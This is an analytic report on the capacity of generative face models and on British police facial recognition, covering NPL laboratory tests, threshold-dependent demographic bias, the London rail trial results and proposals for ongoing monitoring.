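A face generator can produce only a limited number of distinct people, however many pictures it makes. Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, estimated this limit from ArcFace embeddings, which lie on the surface of a sphere. They divided the area covered by all of a generator's faces by the area covered by one person's pictures. With the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%, this gave an upper limit of 1.43 million people for StyleGAN3 and about 11,900 for DCFace. At an FMR of 1%, StyleGAN3's limit fell to about 18,000, because more faces count as the same person under a looser threshold.

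*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, reports that DCFace has generated 20,000 identities. If the estimated limit is right, some of them must be too similar to count as separate at an FMR of 0.1%. Generated fingerprints have the same problem. *Universal Fingerprint Generation* (2024) looks for duplicates by comparing every generated finger with every other, which becomes very slow above 100,000 fingers. Both methods use a matcher to decide who counts as a separate person, so they cannot distinguish a duplicate from a false match.

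Privacy is the strongest reason to accept these problems. European and Illinois laws restrict the collection of face data, and some well-known collections are no longer available. Generated faces can be shared much more freely, but the generators learn from photographs of real people. SynMulti-PIE's developers argue that its faces do not reveal those people's identities, though Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that the developers' evaluation covered only 64 identities.

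Control over the pictures is most useful for finding what causes errors, and a laboratory could then check the result on far fewer real people. For example, if generated faces suggest that turning the head causes more false rejections for one group, the laboratory could photograph a few hundred volunteers at the same angles and measure the size of the difference.

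## British police facial recognition in the laboratory and in use

British police use face recognition in two main ways. In a retrospective search, an operator searches stored photographs for the face of an unknown suspect, using a picture that often comes from a security camera or a phone. In live recognition, software compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watch list of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has tested software for both uses on volunteers. The police then choose the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be for the software to report a match. This choice has a large effect on how many people the software wrongly matches and on who they are.

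### The 2023 test of live recognition

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested NeoFace, a matcher from the Japanese company NEC, for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The volunteers were 401 actors, extras and police cadets, photographed in 2022.

According to the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, NPL found no differences between groups in retrospective searches. For live recognition, it found settings at which the differences were not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, replied that the report confirmed significant race and sex biases and left it to the police to choose settings that mitigate them. Both accounts can be true because the differences appear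 only at some thresholds.

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology says some live systems use a threshold of 0.6. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a stricter 0.64. NPL has since reused the 2022 pictures to test other products, including Corsight's live recognition software (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the pictures makes the products easier to compare, but it also means every test depends on the same 401 people.

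### Searching the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The matcher comes from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory tested the matcher with the 401 volunteers.

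The test database contained about 180,000 photographs. Nearly all were real custody pictures, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. NPL added one picture of each volunteer. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture it had excluded.

Without a threshold, the matcher ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. NPL repeated the analysis at five thresholds to measure false matches as well. The table shows how often the matcher found people who were in the database, followed by the FPIR overall and for each group.

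| Threshold | Right person found | FPIR, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
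| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches with a Black woman's picture returned a false match about 100 times as often as searches with a white woman's. That ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate equals the rate itself, which suggests that all the false matches for white women came from one volunteer. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the Black women's rate is only 2.6 percentage points.

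At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the matcher also missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 99.0% of Asian men and 83.0% of Black men.

### Why the same software passes at one threshold and fails at another

A search returns a false match if the highest score among the strangers in the database exceeds the threshold. For Black women, that highest score exceeded 0.70 in 71.6% of searches, 0.80 in 9.9% and 0.90 in none. White women's scores followed a similar pattern but were lower. At a threshold of 0.90, every group has an FPIR of zero because no stranger in the test scored above it. The groups' scores still differ, so if the threshold is lowered, false matches appear first in the highest-scoring group.

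As with NIST's fairness measures, two ways of measuring the difference can give conflicting results. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between Black and white women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, while the ratio grows from about 5 to about 100.

NPL considers a system equitable if the groups' error rates do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they have no consequences for the people concerned. The second criterion is easier to meet in a small test, where only large differences are statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL judged the differences too small to be significant, although Black women had an FPIR of 1.2% and white women had no false matches.

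FPIR also rises with the size of the database. The Police National Database has about 106 times as many pictures as the test database. If the comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the full database, and the 1.2% for Black women would become about 72%. The real figures would differ, because comparisons are not independent and the police database does not contain equal numbers from each group. But a threshold at which NPL found almost no false matches could still produce many in use, with large differences between groups.

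In a retrospective search, a false match mainly affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect. NPL estimated who these people would be if searches followed the demographic pattern of police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the top-ranked false matches, compared with 7% of arrests. Black women would make up 9%, compared with 1% of arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69%. These differences are partly due to the test database having groups of equal size.

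### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, received NPL's results in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

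At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from about 14,000 searches that return results to 3,500. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7% of the correct matches. Either most of the results the police lost were false, or correct matches score much lower on poor security camera images than on NPL's clear photographs. A force could find out which by rerunning searches from solved cases, in which it knows who the suspect was, at both thresholds.

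The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the matcher finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the group differences are large. The Home Office says these differences arise "in a limited set of circumstances".

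The public learned of the results in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. The Home Office said that trained operators and investigating officers check every possible match, and that the police had reissued their guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the system. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. DIGIT reports that the elected police and crime commissioners of England and Wales said the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design".

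The Home Office also bought a replacement from Idemia, a competitor in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the new matcher made no errors on the same pictures at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. At a much lower threshold, where the overall FPIR was 5%, false matches differed significantly only between age groups. The Cognitec matcher's false matches differed greatly between ethnic groups at an overall rate of 2.7%, so the new matcher appears to be fairer as well as more accurate.

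Differences reappear if the threshold is too strict. At a threshold of 7,727, the new matcher found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women. The error-free result is also limited because the test included only 60 Black women, so by the rule of three, as many as 5% of Black women could still get a false match. NPL again used the 180,000-picture database, so with 19 million pictures the error-free range may be narrower or absent. The Home Office planned to start operational tests in early 2026 and to use NPL's findings when choosing the settings.

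### Half a million faces at London stations

British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began a trial of live facial recognition in London on 11 February 2026. The force uses NEC's NeoFace M40 matcher and relies on NPL's earlier test of it (British Transport Police (2026)). According to the force's FAQ, the threshold is 0.64 and the watch list contains only custody pictures that the force holds (British Transport Police).

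By June, facial recognition cameras at London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones (Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026)). In September, Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that the total had passed 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, at a cost of about £320,000. Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, adds that the false alert was the only alert in 18 deployments. These totals come from the press. British Transport Police's own publications confirm the dates, software and threshold, and the force has promised a full assessment after the trial. In August, it extended the trial to November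 and added Underground stations (British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026)).

One false alert in 500,000 scans is a rate of 2 per million, but the true rate could be higher. If the scans are independent and the expected number of false alerts is λ, the chance of seeing at most one is

e^(−λ) (1 + λ)

This falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74. Dividing by 500,000 gives a 95% upper limit of about 9.5 false alerts per million scans.

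The scans are not independent, because commuters pass the same cameras repeatedly. If the 500,000 scans came from 100,000 people who each passed five times, and each person either always or never triggered a false alert, the upper limit would be about 47 per million people. Both limits apply only to similar stations and passengers, with the same watch list and threshold.

The limit is still stricter than official guidance. The College of Policing advises that false alerts should usually affect no more than one in 1,000 people scanned, a rate that would have allowed about 500 false alerts in the rail trial.

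### How many wanted people did the cameras miss?

The false alert rate does not measure how many wanted people walked past without triggering an alert. If W people on the watch list passed the cameras and the system recognises a share r of them, the expected number of correct alerts is r × W. When there are no correct alerts, the rule of three limits this expected number to about 3. The trial's totals therefore fit both a system that recognises 90% of wanted people, in which case probably no more than three passed, and one that recognises only 10%, in which case as many as 30 could have passed.

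The Metropolitan Police had very different results with a threshold of 0.6. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, its cameras scanned more than three million faces in 2024–25 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct. The correct alerts led to 962 arrests. At the same rate of correct alerts per face, scanning 500,000 faces would have produced about 340.

The watch list probably explains much of the difference. The Metropolitan Police's lists in January 2026 had about 16,800 entries. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes a typical list as having several hundred to a few thousand entries. It does not include people wanted only by other forces.

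Location may also matter. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists four city-centre deployments in December 2025 and January 2026 that produced 40 alerts from about 74,000 faces. A one-day deployment at the airport, with a watch list of similar size, produced two alerts from about 12,000 faces, less than a third of the city-centre rate. Wanted people can also see the signs at a station and take another route.

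The remaining explanation is that the cameras failed to recognise people who did pass. British Transport Police warns that crowds can increase missed matches and false alerts, and that strong sunlight and partly hidden faces cause problems. To measure missed matches, it puts police volunteers on a separate "Blue Watchlist" and has them walk past the cameras. If the system recognised volunteers in all of 20 independent passes, the force could be 95% confident that the system would recognise volunteers in at least 86% of such passes.

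Wanted people may be harder to recognise than these volunteers, who know about the test, usually walk past at the start of a deployment and may have more recent photographs. The policy requires the force to record the recognition rate but does not list it among the results to publish. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a table of results from ports, has no column for missed people either.

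### From the laboratory to the street

The table compares NPL's test of the database matcher with the two police uses.

| | NPL's database test | Police National Database | London rail trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pictures | About 180,000 | About 19 million | Typically hundreds to a few thousand |
| New pictures | Clear photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes | Security cameras, phones, doorbells, social media | Moving passengers, often with 20 to 100 pixels between the eyes |
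| Lighting | Even for custody-style pictures, uncontrolled for the rest | Uncontrolled | Depends on the station and time of day |
| People searched for or scanned | 401 volunteers | Mostly unknown suspects | Anyone who walks past |
| Human review | Not part of the results | Operator and investigating officer | Operator and officer at the station |

With so many differences, a laboratory FPIR cannot be carried over to a station, even for the same matcher and threshold.

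Human review can also make the published rates hard to interpret. The transport police's policy distinguishes the software's false alerts from those that remain after an operator dismisses the obvious mistakes. A low rate after review may mean that the software made few mistakes or that the operator dismissed many. Officers can also classify an alert as correct without stopping the person. In Hammersmith in January 2026, the Metropolitan Police counted eight correct alerts, one of them unconfirmed.

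Reviewing alerts does not catch every mistake. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says that police detained him for 30 minutes after live facial recognition in London wrongly matched him to someone else. A strict threshold removes most of the obvious mismatches, so the false alerts that reach officers will often involve people who look alike.

### The police case and the critics' case

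The police base their case for live facial recognition on its results. The Metropolitan Police says that the technology has led to more than 2,100 arrests, and that scanning three million faces in a year produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). The judicial review found the force's use of the technology lawful. A trial with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned over 470,000 people and produced one false alert (Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). The trial also led to more than 170 arrests. The force planned to install fixed cameras in the West End by December 2026 (Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*).

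The Croydon deployment and the rail trial scanned similar numbers of faces and each produced one false alert, but only the Croydon deployment led to arrests. A low false alert rate therefore does not show that a deployment is useful. Arrest numbers are better evidence, but they do not show how many arrests officers would have made anyway. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* objects that the force has not released its full Croydon evaluation, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

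The error rate for facial recognition is much lower when calculated per face scanned than per alert. British Transport Police tells passengers that about one in 230,000 "recognitions" was wrong when the Metropolitan Police used the technology. This must mean faces scanned, because the cameras produced only about 2,000 alerts in a year. About one in 208 of those alerts was wrong, which is still a good result for an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. The rail trial produced only one alert, which was wrong.

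Critics also object to how police use the technology. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that bias can enter when senior officers choose locations and when officers on the street decide whom to stop. Big Brother Watch regards scanning people without suspicion as mass surveillance, an objection that would apply even if the system made no matching errors.

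The Metropolitan Police reported that eight of its ten false alerts in a year involved Black people (BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). The force says that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the racial make-up of both the passers-by and the watch list. If false alerts were independent and equally likely for everyone, eight or more out of ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time if half of the passers-by were Black, but only 0.04% of the time if a quarter were.

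### What continuous monitoring would have to record

For many deployments, police forces already publish the threshold, the size of the watch list, the number of alerts and the estimated number of faces scanned. To explain a result like the rail trial's, they would also have to publish how often the system recognised volunteers, how many times the volunteers walked past the camera, and the light and crowding at the time. Volunteers should walk past throughout the day, and some should have older reference pictures like those of wanted people.

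A useful record would separate the software's alerts from the operators' decisions. For each alert, it would include whether an operator dismissed the alert, whether officers stopped the person, how they confirmed the identity and how long the stop lasted. It would also include the software version, so that a force can start a new count after an update. The transport police delete alerts within 24 hours, so staff would have to extract these details before then.

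False alerts are so rare that counting them is a slow way to notice a problem. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of about 3.3 per million, 500,000 scans produce 1.7 false alerts on average. If an update doubled the rate, the force would still have about a 16% chance of seeing one or none in that many scans. A force could notice changes sooner by counting scores just below the threshold, for example between 0.60 and 0.64. It would not need to keep any pictures or stop anyone, though some of these scores would come from wanted people the system had missed.

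Measuring differences between groups is harder, because the force needs to know the makeup of the whole crowd as well as who triggered an alert. Observers could estimate this from a sample, but classifying people by race would also intrude on their privacy. The composition of the watch list is easier to publish, and the transport police already plan to monitor it.

Each record of a Police National Database search would need to include the threshold, the number of candidates, the operator's decision and what the investigation later established. Forces could then count how many people in each group they had questioned because of a false match. When the police chiefs changed the threshold in 2024, such records would have shown how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person.
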